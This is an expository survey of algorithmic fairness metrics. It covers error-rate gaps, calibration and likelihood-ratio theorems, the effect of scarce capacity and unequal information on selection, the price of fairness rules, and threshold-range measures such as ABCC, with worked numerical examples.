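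A change in a group's scores far from the threshold can also nearly close a gap in false positive rates. With 1,000 people in group A and a threshold of 0.5, there are 125 false positives among the 500 people without the outcome, a rate of 0.25, compared with 0.125 in group B. Now suppose another 500 people join group A, all with scores below 0.2 and averaging 0.1. None of them passes the threshold and 450 lack the outcome, so A's false positive rate falls to 125/950, or 0.13, which is close to B's, although the decisions for the original 1,000 people have not changed.

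The best-known dispute over error rates concerns COMPAS, a tool that gives American courts a score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the dispute began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups.

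*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) describes a hypothetical county with the same defendants, except that police arrest Black residents far more often for minor offenses. The extra arrests would add many low-risk Black defendants and could make the two groups' error rates roughly equal. The less fair policing would then lead an auditor who relied on error rates to rate the algorithm as fairer.

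Precision is also infra-marginal, so a popular test of discrimination, the outcome test, can mislead. It compares success rates among the people selected. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the test treats this as a sign that the bank may have held Black applicants to a higher standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes a hypothetical lender that requires a 50% chance of repayment from everyone, yet 71% of borrowers repay in one group and 64% in the other. The same problem arises in the unequal-risk example. At a threshold of 0.5, precision is 75% in A and 67% in B, so the test would wrongly indicate that A's members faced a higher threshold.

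### When one group leads on every measure

In the unequal-risk example, group A has the higher rate on all four measures at every threshold. Camp proves that this always happens under two conditions.

The main one is the monotone likelihood ratio condition, which requires that the ratio of A's density to B's never falls as the score rises. Gaebler and Goel give an equivalent version that is easier to picture, in which A's share of the people at each score never falls as the score rises. In the unequal-risk example, the ratio is 1/(2(1 − x)), which rises with the score. If the groups are equally large, A makes up a third of the people with scores near 0, half of those at 0.5 and nearly all of those near 1.

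The other condition is a loose form of calibration. At each score, the outcome must be equally common in both groups, and higher scores must correspond to higher outcome rates. The scores don't need to be probabilities, so the theorem can cover a scale from 1 to 10.

Under these conditions, at any threshold that selects some but not all of each group, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. Its precision and the share of its rejected members who have the outcome are at least as high as in the other group. Earlier theorems by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect score can't be calibrated within groups and also equalize both kinds of error. Those theorems left open the possibility of equalizing one kind, but that is also impossible under Camp's conditions.

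Camp also proves lower bounds on the ratios between the groups' rates. They use the false negative rate, which is the share of people with the outcome who are not selected, or 1 minus the true positive rate. At every threshold, at least one of these two inequalities holds:

- B's false negative rate divided by A's is at least A's base rate divided by B's.
- A's false positive rate divided by B's is at least the share of B without the outcome divided by the share of A without it.

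A matching pair of bounds applies to selection and rejection rates. In the unequal-risk example, the base rates are 1/2 and 1/3, so the bounds are 1.5 and 1.33.

| Ratio | Value at threshold t | Bound | Bound met when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False negative rates, B/A | 3 − 2t | 1.5 | t ≤ 3/4 |
| False positive rates, A/B | 1/(1 − t) | 1.33 | t ≥ 1/4 |
| Selection rates, A/B | 1/(1 − t) | 1.5 | t ≥ 1/3 |
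| Rejection rates, B/A | 2 − t | 1.33 | t ≤ 2/3 |

At every threshold, at least one bound in each pair holds, and in the middle of the scale both do. The false negative bound can fail only if A has more missed cases per head than B, which requires A to have the higher density somewhere below the threshold. By the likelihood ratio condition, A then has the higher density everywhere above the threshold. A therefore has more false positives per head, which is enough to meet the other bound.

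Camp notes that the guideline in some popular fairness toolkits is to keep such ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. With base rates of 1/2 and 1/3, no model that meets Camp's conditions has both error-rate ratios in that range at any shared threshold, because one of them is always at least 1.33.

Camp checked the theorem on ProPublica's COMPAS data. The scores were roughly calibrated across Black and white defendants, and the ratio of the two densities rose with the score. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as high risk. The two densities are about equal at 5, so both error-rate bounds hold there. By the slope rule, the gap in selection rates is also close to its widest there.

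### When the condition fails

The base rates determine which group has the higher rates when the likelihood ratio condition holds, but not otherwise. For example, the models selected non-German jobseekers at a higher rate than Germans when the threshold was low, even though Germans were slightly more likely to become long-term unemployed.

One group can have both a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate than another. In the unequal-information example, B has no scores near 0 or 1 and twice A's density in the middle, so the ratio of A's density to B's falls and then rises as the score increases. At a threshold of 0.5, the selection rates are equal, but B's true positive rate is 0.625, compared with 0.75 for A, and its false positive rate is 0.375, compared with 0.25 for A. Under the likelihood ratio condition, a group with a lower true positive rate would also have a lower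 false positive rate.

The condition also supports a better test for double standards. If it holds, a group with both a lower selection rate and a higher precision must have faced a higher threshold, because that combination can't occur when the threshold is the same for everyone. Gaebler and Goel applied this test to 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

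They also show how the test can go wrong. In another hypothetical case, a lender again requires a 50% chance of repayment from everybody. It lends to 38% of one group, of whom 67% repay, and to 50% of the other, of whom 62% repay. The test would indicate discrimination against the first group where there is none. The repayment rates differ because the lender can tell good and bad risks apart more easily in the first group, so that group's scores are more spread out.

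Gaebler and Goel compared Black and Hispanic people with white people in data on online loans, law school applicants, COMPAS scores and police searches, and found that the condition held approximately in every case. They had to estimate the risks from incomplete data. For example, a lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan.

Designers can also build scores that avoid Camp's result. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at a chosen shared threshold, and they build such scores for COMPAS. By Camp's theorem, these scores must violate the likelihood ratio condition if base rates differ. Error rates that are equal at the chosen threshold may still differ at others. Smola and Smola prove that if a score can take infinitely many values, equal error rates at any finite number of thresholds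 do not guarantee equal rates at the rest.

### A threshold sweep on matching faces

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, measured several gaps between groups while raising the threshold of a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. A model called FaceNet scored the similarity of each pair, and pairs above the threshold counted as a match. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard dataset with no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names: A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z. The study therefore tests how fairness measures behave and provides no evidence about bias against any real group.

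As the threshold rose, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups fell from about 0.17 to about 0.07. The false positive gap shrank towards zero, and the false negative gap grew. This fits the unequal-risk example, where the false positive gap peaks at a lower threshold than the false negative gap. The size of the false negative gap is unclear, because Alsayed describes it as low and relatively stable in one place and as approaching 1 in another. A gap near 1 would mean the system recognized almost every genuine pair in one part of the alphabet and almost none in another.

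Alsayed also proposes an index of disagreement between measures, based on how differently they score and rank the groups. Zero means complete agreement, and Alsayed takes values above 1 as evidence of substantial disagreement. The index was 1.14 at a threshold of 0.20 and 1.10 at 0.28. For a second model, ArcFace, it ranged from 0.99 to 1.05.

However, the formula is flawed because it compares accuracy, where higher is better, directly with error rates, where lower is better. In Alsayed's results for the four groups at a single threshold, A–F does best and S–Z worst on accuracy and both error rates, so the order is the same on all three measures. For these results, the formula gives about 0.91 as written, but about 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate. (The results are also inconsistent, since the listed error rates imply accuracies of 0.90 to 0.97, but the listed accuracies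 are 0.83 to 0.90.) The high values of the index are therefore weak evidence that fairness measures conflict. The opposite movements of the two error gaps are better evidence, though Alsayed leaves statistical significance tests to future work.

### Are error gaps evidence of unfair treatment?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that differences in error rates are usually poor evidence of unfairness. Their main example is diabetes screening, with risk estimates based on age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the white Americans had the disease. Medical researchers recommended screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, because at that point the benefits of a blood test outweigh its costs. That threshold selects 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it selects 79% of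 the Asian Americans and 67% of the white Americans.

At a shared threshold, every patient gets the decision that is best for them, given what is known about their risk, even though healthy Asian Americans are more likely than healthy white Americans to get an unnecessary test. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a test they should have, and some low-risk white Americans would get one they don't need. Equalizing the false positive rates would lead to similar mistakes.

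Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the example is typical. For almost every set of group risk distributions, in a precise mathematical sense, the policy with the best results for individuals violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. In their view, such gaps reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. The proof assumes that any number of people can be selected and that each decision affects only the person concerned. They treat college admissions separately because places are limited and people disagree about the goals.

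The argument depends on the risk estimates being right, and calibration alone can't establish that. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record arrests. Suppose two defendants are equally likely to offend, but heavier policing in one neighborhood raises one defendant's chance of arrest from 0.30 to 0.45. A threshold of 0.4 separates them, even though the scores predict arrests correctly. Error rates based on arrests contain the same bias, so they can't reveal it either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less racially skewed than drug arrests.

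Calibrated scores can also be less informative than they need to be. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated poor measurements of age and body mass index for Asian Americans, the estimates stayed calibrated but moved towards the group's average, and the share above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%. A bank could exploit this deliberately by scoring applicants only on their ZIP code, which would give creditworthy Black applicants the same scores as neighbors who default more often.

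In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose populations differ, so unequal performance doesn't prove that the model is at fault. They also conclude that if the data misrepresent the population, neither comparisons of performance nor the usual alternatives are reliable without explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

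Others accept the risk estimates but argue that unequal errors still matter. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, state the underlying principle that people who are alike in the respect relevant to the decision should be treated alike, whatever their group. In the unequal-risk example with a threshold of 0.5, half of the people in B who have the outcome are not selected, compared with a quarter of those in A. If selection brings help, people in B who need it are twice as likely to miss out. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, regards this as a systematic disadvantage for groups with lower average outcomes and shows that it can arise even when the predictions ignore group membership.

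In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the idea that fairness is only a matter of calibration. He argues that people don't think a lack of calibration is enough to make an ordinary hiring decision unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Which group bears the more harmful errors depends on what the organisation is deciding. Under Camp's conditions, a shared threshold always leads to a higher rate of wrongful detention in the higher-risk group when the decision is whom to detain, and a higher rate of missed help in the lower-risk group when the decision is whom to help.

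The two sides partly answer different questions. An error gap at a shared threshold is poor evidence of a double standard, and the diabetes example shows that closing it can hurt both groups. But the gap does measure how the harm from imperfect prediction is divided between groups among people with the same outcome, and that harm can be reduced. Elzayn and Goldin prove that for scores calibrated within groups, a weighted sum of the true and false positive gaps, averaged over all thresholds, is proportional to the model's mean squared error. If the base rates stay the same, halving that error halves the sum.

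An organisation can reduce gaps in error rates between groups, on average, by predicting more accurately, without setting different thresholds for them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that differences in overall error rates often indicate that decision-makers have invested too little in accuracy for one group. Whether they should invest more depends on how much better data would cost and how much harm the errors do, and decision-makers may have strategic reasons not to reduce the gap.

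## What scarce capacity and unequal information do to the gap

When an organisation has a fixed number of places, its capacity determines the threshold, so a budget cut can change the gap between groups without anyone touching the model. In the unequal-risk example, write s for group A's selection rate, 1 − t. Group B's rate is then s². The groups are the same size, so the capacity c is the average of the two rates:

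c = (s + s²)/2.

Solving this for s gives the threshold at each capacity. B's share of the places is s²/(s + s²), or s/(1 + s).

| Capacity | Threshold | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Selection gap | B's share of places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.38 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.24 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.83 | 17.1% | 2.9% | 0.14 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.96% | 0.04% | 0.02 | 2% |

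Group B contains 40% of the people who have the outcome, and at 50% capacity it gets nearly 40% of the places. At 1% capacity, with 1,000 people in each group, there are 20 places, and B gets less than half a place on average. The selection gap still shrinks from 0.24 to 0.02 as capacity falls from 50% to 1%.

Moon and Guha (2026) warn in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that a small gap of this kind can reassure policymakers while applicants see something very different. In their example, from the shelter population of a large North American city, a rule offers housing to families before single adults, and refugee claimants are more likely than other residents to be in families. With housing for 5% of the population, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other residents would get it. The gap is about one percentage point, but a refugee claimant's chance is 26%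 higher than another resident's.

Cutting the budget further would not change that 26%. As long as there are fewer places than families, the rule amounts to a lottery among families, so cuts reduce both groups' places by the same proportion. Scarcity pushes the selection ratio to an extreme only if one group is nearly absent from the top of the ranking. In the unequal-risk example, B's density falls to zero at a score of 1, so its selection ratio falls towards zero as capacity shrinks. An agency can also fix the split in advance. When Moon and Guha reserve 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults, the refugees' advantage drops to 13% and stays there however small the budget.

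### Do better predictions widen the ratio?

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that accuracy makes the effect of scarcity worse. In their model, need follows a normal distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and averages that differ by Δ. The organisation sees only a score,

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε,

where Z is the person's need, ε is random noise and ρ measures how well the score ranks people. At ρ = 1 the ranking is perfect, and at ρ = 0 it is a lottery. They show that at high thresholds the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' selection rates grows roughly as t × ρ × Δ. Scarcity raises t, so the same improvement in ρ has a larger effect on the ratio when places are few.

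In their simulation, with Δ = 0.5, a perfect ranking and 5% capacity, the rates are 7.4% and 2.6%. With ρ = 0.2, the same formula gives about 5.5% and 4.5%. The noise, which Moon and colleagues call "an unintentional equity buffer", lifts some members of the lower-need group over the threshold and so gives places to people with less need.

Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in two sets of real scores. At 5% capacity, a model of five-year mortality among American breast cancer patients would select 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. At the same capacity, a measure of how far Toronto child welfare cases had strayed from their goals would select 9.1% of families in the inner city and 3.2% in the outer city. The Toronto data cover only 583 families, so 5% capacity means about 29 of them. In both cases, they varied accuracy by adding noise to the existing scores, which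 shows the effect of a worse ranking but not of a better one.

Better predictions do not necessarily widen the ratio when the outcome is yes or no. Perfect predictions would give everyone who has the outcome a score of 1, so the scores could not rank these people against each other. In the unequal-risk example, the organisation would then draw lots among them, and B would get 40% of the places at any capacity up to about 42%. With the original scores, B gets 2% of the places at 1% capacity.

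The German jobseeker data don't show a simple link between accuracy and gaps either. Kern and colleagues retrained their boosted trees on data from 2015 alone, which made the model slightly less accurate. The gap between non-Germans and Germans shrank from −0.12 to −0.08 at the top 25%, but grew from −0.06 to −0.07 at the top 10%.

Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies could rank less finely, for example by holding a lottery among everyone above a certain score. In the unequal-risk example, with places for 1% of people, a lottery among the top 10% would raise B's share of places from 2% to 15%, but the proportion of places going to people with the outcome would fall from 99% to 91%.

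### When less is known about one group

So far the groups have differed in risk. In the unequal-information example they don't, but B's scores stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Capacity | Threshold | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | B's share of places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 35% | 0.6 | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
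| 65% | 0.4 | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 70% | 90% | 56% |

At 10% capacity, all the discounts go to customers in A. The phone company would send them to 36% of the customers in A who are about to leave and to none of those in B, although the same number are about to leave in each group.

This happens because a calibrated score moves away from the group's average only when there is evidence to move it. If places are few, a customer needs strong evidence of leaving to get one, and B's customers miss out because their short records never contain it. If there are places for most people, only customers with strong evidence of staying miss out. B's records don't contain that either, so B's customers get places.

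The groups tie at 50% capacity because both sets of scores are symmetrical around the same average. If the outcome were rare or the scores were skewed, they would usually tie at a different capacity. Limited records might also explain why non-Germans' scores clustered in the middle in the German study, but Kern and colleagues did not test that.

The direction of the effect depends on calibration. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) study a selector who ranks candidates by raw estimates, such as test results, without allowing for how noisy they are. The two groups have the same average quality and the same spread, but the estimates for one group contain more random error. That group is overrepresented when the selector can take fewer than half of the candidates and underrepresented when the selector can take more than half, the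 opposite of what happens in the unequal-information example.

A calculation with their model shows why. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the selector measures A exactly but B with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The error spreads out B's raw estimates, so more of them are very high. At 10% capacity, the selector takes about 6% of A and 14% of B. A selector who knew about the error would move each of B's estimates halfway to the average, leaving them less spread out than A's. The selector would then take about 14% of A and 6% of B.

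Whether a fairness rule lowers the quality of the people selected also depends on whether the selector uses raw or corrected estimates. The people chosen by raw estimates are on average 1.39 standard deviations better than the typical candidate. If the selector has to take 10% of each group, that rises to 1.50, because the rule removes some candidates from B who scored high by luck. Corrected estimates without any rule give 1.53. Emelianov and colleagues prove that in their model, demographic parity improves on raw estimates whenever raw estimates would select the groups at different rates. But if the estimates only decide whom to interview and the interview then reveals true quality, parity at the first stage can lower the quality of the final selection.

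### Tail dominance

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, analyse the general case of calibrated scores and few places. They describe the information gap by comparing the upper tails of the groups' score distributions. One group has tail dominance over another from a score t₀ if, at every threshold from t₀ upwards, the share of its members who pass is at least as large as the other group's. In the unequal-information example, A has tail dominance over B from 0.5.

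Tail dominance can reflect a difference in risk or a difference in what the organisation knows about each group. In the unequal-risk example, A has tail dominance from 0 because its members are more likely to have the outcome. Tail dominance indicates a difference in what the organisation knows only when the base rates are equal.

In their first simulation, they drew scores for two equally large groups from normal distributions with a mean of 0.05, and gave the better-known group twice the variance of the other. With 1% capacity, over 80% of the places went to the better-known group. But they also set negative scores to zero, which raised the average to about 0.085 in that group and 0.070 in the other. If the scores are calibrated, the better-known group therefore also has the higher base rate.

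A second simulation avoids the problem. Both groups have an average score of 0.00235 after negative scores are set to zero, but one group's scores have ten times the variance of the other's. At 1% capacity, the better-known group gets every place.

### The price of equal opportunity

One remedy is to require equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that when base rates are equal and one group has tail dominance, this rule selects the other group at a rate at least as high, and often higher. The organisation makes more mistakes when it selects from the group it knows less about, so it must select a larger share of that group to find the same share of its qualified members.

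In the unequal-information example at 10% capacity, equal opportunity requires thresholds of 0.91 for A and 0.69 for B. These thresholds select 8.6% of A and 11.4% of B, which gives B about 57% of the places. People with the outcome have a 16% chance of selection in either group, instead of 36% in A and zero in B.

Bachmat and Livni Navon measure how much a fairness rule reduces correct selections, meaning people who are selected and have the outcome. The price of fairness is the highest number of correct selections an organisation could achieve without the rule, divided by the highest number it can achieve with it. Without a rule, the selected members of A have an average score of 0.9, so correct selections make up 9.0% of the population. With equal opportunity they make up 8.2%, so the price of fairness is about 1.09.

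The loss is small here because the best candidates in B still have scores close to 0.75. It can be far larger when an organisation knows almost nothing about one group and the outcome is rare. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the outcome, and the organisation has 100 places. It knows exactly who has the outcome in A but can't tell anyone apart in B, so everybody in B has a score of 0.01.

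If the decision maker gives all 100 places to A, it makes 100 correct selections. Equal opportunity requires it to select as many people with the outcome from B as from A, but on average only one in 100 places given to B goes to such a person. It must therefore give about 99 places to B and one to A, which yields about two correct selections in total. Equal opportunity thus reduces the number of correct selections by a factor of 50. If only 10 people in each group had the outcome and there were 10 places, the factor would be 500. It has no upper limit, because it keeps rising as the outcome becomes rarer.

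The same problem affects max-min fairness, a rule from research on dividing resources. The rule maximizes the number of correct selections per head in the group where that number is lowest. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that when base rates are equal and places are scarce, it leads to the same allocation as equal opportunity.

### Rules with a limited price

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two rules that can't lead to losses of this size. One is proportional fairness, which, when the two groups are equally large, maximises the product of their correct selections. Neither group can end up with no correct selections, since the product would then be zero, but a group doesn't get more places simply because correct selections are hard to make in it. They prove that, for calibrated scores, this rule always achieves at least half of the correct selections possible without it.

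The argument is short. Write H for a group's number of correct selections and t for its threshold. At the best allocation, moving one place from B to A must raise A's total by the same proportion as it lowers B's, so

t_A / H_A = t_B / H_B.

Everyone in B who gets a place has a score of at least t_B, so H_B is at least t_B times the number of B's places. The equation then implies that H_A is at least t_A times that same number. If the organisation moved all of B's places to A, each would add at most t_A, because everyone in A with a higher score already has a place. So the move could add at most H_A, which would at most double the total.

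Their other proposal, achievable equal opportunity, compares the number of correct selections in each group with the number the organisation could make if it gave that group every place. People it couldn't have found even then don't count. In the extreme case above, the organisation could find 100 people by giving all 100 places to A, but only one by giving them all to B. The rule requires it to reach the same fraction of each maximum, so it splits the places evenly and finds about 50 people instead of two. Proportional fairness leads to the same split.

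| Rule at 10% capacity, unequal-information example | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Correct selections, share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness rule | 20% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Proportional fairness | 9.9% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 9.9% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| Equal opportunity | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.2% |

The four fairness rules differ little here, and all of them lose far fewer correct selections than the guarantees allow. The losses are larger in Bachmat and Livni Navon's second simulation. About 23 people in 10,000 have the outcome, and the organisation finds 1.6 of them without a fairness rule, 1.3 with proportional fairness and 1.1 with equal opportunity. (They give these counts per 1,000 people, but the average score of 0.00235 implies 10,000.) In a third simulation, with different distributions and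 15% capacity, proportional fairness loses only about 4% of the correct selections, and max-min fairness, the counterpart of equal opportunity, loses about 8%.

The guarantees weaken outside the case of two equal groups. For proportional fairness, the guaranteed fraction is the better-known group's share of the population, so it is only a tenth if that group is a tenth of the population. For achievable equal opportunity with m groups, the fraction is 1/m. Bachmat and Livni Navon construct a case that comes arbitrarily close to this limit, so no better general guarantee is possible.

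All of these results assume that scores are calibrated within each group, or nearly so, and that every correct selection is equally valuable. Someone who thinks it matters more to reach the first few people in a neglected group than a few more in a well-served one could accept a larger loss of correct selections overall.

### More places or better predictions?

An organisation can also spend money on adding places or improving its predictions. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* compares how much each option increases the share of high-risk people that a program reaches. Its main measure, the prediction-access ratio, is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equally small increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. If the ratio is 3, extra capacity is the better investment as long as it costs less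 than three times as much as the improvement in prediction.

In a model with normally distributed outcomes and errors, the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of people are at high risk, and there is capacity for no more than that share. The ratio becomes very large when capacity is tiny. Improving the predictions helps more when they explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone at high risk.

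The German data fit this pattern. The study's model of how long jobseekers stay unemployed had an R² of 0.15, which is typical of such systems. Screening 15% of jobseekers, about the share who become long-term unemployed, would miss most of those at high risk. To reach three-quarters of them, the agency would have to screen roughly 40% of all jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper reached only 1–8% fewer of the people at high risk than the full model, and the agency could make up the difference by screening more people.

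None of this shows which investment would do more to reduce the gap between groups. The study reports no results by group, and it simulates better predictions by shrinking everyone's errors in the same proportion. It suggests that planners could model improvements for particular groups, such as people in rural areas, but leaves such uneven improvements to future work.

In the unequal-information example, the better investment can depend on which of the two goals the organisation pursues. Suppose it starts at 10% capacity and can either double its places or learn as much about B as it knows about A.

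| Investment | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Selection gap | Correct selections, share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 9.0% |
| Double the capacity | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 16.4% |
| Equal information about B | 10% | 10% | 0 | 9.5% |

Doubling the capacity reaches far more people with the outcome without taking a place from anyone, but it leaves the gap unchanged. Better information about group B closes the gap but reaches hardly any more of them, and it moves half of group A's places to B. Either investment raises B's selection rate from 0% to 10%.

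If the groups differ in risk instead, extra places can widen the gap while making the ratio less extreme. In the unequal-risk example, raising capacity from 10% to 20% increases B's share of the places from 15% to 23%, but the selection gap grows from 0.14 to 0.21.

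## Measuring unfairness over a range of possible thresholds

When the phone company trains its model, it may not know how many discounts its budget will cover, so it can't tell how large the selection gap will be. The company could retrain the model every time the budget changes, but De Vos and colleagues point out that this can cost too much. The company therefore needs a way to compare models before it knows the threshold.

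Thresholds also change for other reasons. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of colleges, where the numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year, and doctors, who may adjust the threshold for a diagnosis based on a patient's family history.

Correcting a model at one threshold doesn't keep it fair at others. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) applied several standard bias-reduction methods to Adult, a dataset of US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When they changed the share of people selected, the corrected models' demographic parity varied widely.

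### The area between two curves

Han and colleagues propose two measures that cover every threshold at once. The first, ABPC, is the area between the groups' probability density curves:

ABPC = ∫₀¹ |f_A(x) − f_B(x)| dx.

It is 0 if the two densities are identical and 2 if the groups' scores don't overlap at all. The second, ABCC, is the area between the cumulative distribution curves. Write F_A(t) for the share of group A with scores of t or less, and F_B(t) for the same share of B. Then

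ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt,

which can range from 0 to 1.

ABCC is the average size of the selection gap G(t) over thresholds drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone scores either above t or at or below it, so F_A(t) is 1 − S_A(t), and the difference between the two cumulative curves has the same size as G(t). Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) had already proved that ABCC equals this average in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*. The average is zero exactly when selection rates are equal at every threshold, which they call "strong demographic parity".

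They also prove that ABCC is the smallest average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. Among the ten customers in the first example, the highest scores in A and B are 0.9 and 0.7, the second highest are 0.8 and 0.6, and so on down to 0.3 and 0.1. Each member of B scores 0.2 less than the member of A with the same rank, so ABCC is 0.2. Adding 0.2 to all of B's scores would make the two groups' scores identical. If the threshold were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, this change would alter the decision for 20% of B's members on average.

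| Example | ABPC | ABCC | Largest selection gap | Difference in average scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal risk | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Unequal information | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

Which example is less fair depends on whether ABPC or ABCC is used. Half of ABPC is the largest gap in selection rates that any rule based on the scores could produce, including a rule that selects only people whose scores fall within a certain range. In the unequal-information example, a rule that selects everyone with a score between 0.25 and 0.75 would select all of B and half of A, a gap of 0.5. ABCC covers only rules that select everyone above a threshold, and in this example those rules produce gaps of at most 0.25.

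The last column is a common shortcut for measuring demographic parity, but it can miss a disparity completely. In the unequal-information example, the groups have the same average score but different selection rates at almost every threshold. Han and colleagues found a less extreme case in a model that predicts employment from US census data. A training penalty on the difference in average scores cut that difference between women and men by 94% and the selection gap at a threshold of 0.5 by 81%, but it cut ABCC by only 54%, from 0.071 to 0.033.

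### Restricting the measures to the decision region

De Vos and colleagues object that the whole-range measures count gaps at thresholds nobody would use. A company that can afford offers only for customers with high scores will never set its threshold at 0.1. They therefore restrict both measures to the decision region, the range of scores in which the organisation may set its threshold, which they take to run from a lowest threshold τ up to 1:

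ABPC_τ = ∫_τ¹ |f_A(x) − f_B(x)| dx,

ABCC_τ = ∫_τ¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt.

With τ = 0 these are the original measures. The link to selection gaps also carries over. An average over the region is the integral divided by the region's width, so

ABCC_τ = (1 − τ) × the average size of the selection gap over thresholds drawn evenly from τ to 1.

No gap can be larger than 1, so ABCC_τ can't be larger than 1 − τ. When τ is 0.7, the maximum is 0.3, so a value that looks small can correspond to a large gap. For a model trained on Adult without a fairness penalty, De Vos and colleagues report an ABCC_τ of 0.02 at τ = 0.7. Dividing by 0.3 gives an average gap of about 7 percentage points.

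The same conversion shows a problem in their results for a phone company. To see how the measures respond to biased records, they took public data on 7,032 customers and changed the labels of some customers of one sex from "stayed" to "left". With 75% of that sex's "stayed" labels changed, they report an ABCC_τ of 0.19, which would mean an average gap of 63 points. But the selection gap at a threshold is the difference between the areas under the two density curves above it, so no gap in the region can be larger than ABPC_τ. They give ABPC_τ as 0.43, or 43 points, so the two figures can't both be exact. One possible cause is that density estimates usually smooth the scores, which can push part of a curve past 1 and make ABPC_τ too small.

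De Vos and colleagues recommend ABCC_τ over ABPC_τ for choosing a model, because ABPC_τ ignores how far apart the groups' scores are. In an example adapted from theirs, the groups' scores under one model match except that 10% of group A scores 0.9 and the corresponding 10% of group B scores 0.75. A's selection rate is 10 percentage points higher at any threshold between those two scores. Under a second model, those members of B score 0.85, so the gap appears only between 0.85 and 0.9. Over the region from 0.7 to 1, ABPC_τ is 0.2 for both models, while ABCC_τ is 0.015 for the first and 0.005 for the second. A threshold drawn uniformly at random from that region would produce the gap half the time with the first model and one time in six with the second.

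ABCC is also easier to estimate. An analyst can calculate it directly from a list of scores, but must decide how much to smooth the scores to calculate ABPC. Han and colleagues prove that the estimation error for ABCC shrinks faster than the error for ABPC as the sample grows.

ABPC has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the scores. If a developer halved every score, the ranking would stay the same, and a company with a fixed number of places would select the same people. ABPC would not change, but ABCC would halve. Han and colleagues list this kind of invariance as one of two requirements for a good measure. ABCC meets only the other requirement, which is that the measure is zero exactly when demographic parity holds at every threshold. The restricted ABPC_τ loses the advantage, because halving the scores would move people out of the region unless the company halved τ too.

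### The largest gap in the region

The average gap can be small even when the gap at some thresholds is large. *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* (Jin, Li and Feng, 2024) compares two models trained to treat men and women in the Adult data equally. The first had the lower average gap (ABCC), 0.066 against 0.072, but its selection gap reached 0.24 at its worst threshold. The second was Jin, Li and Feng's own model, trained to keep the largest gap small, and its gap never exceeded 0.14.

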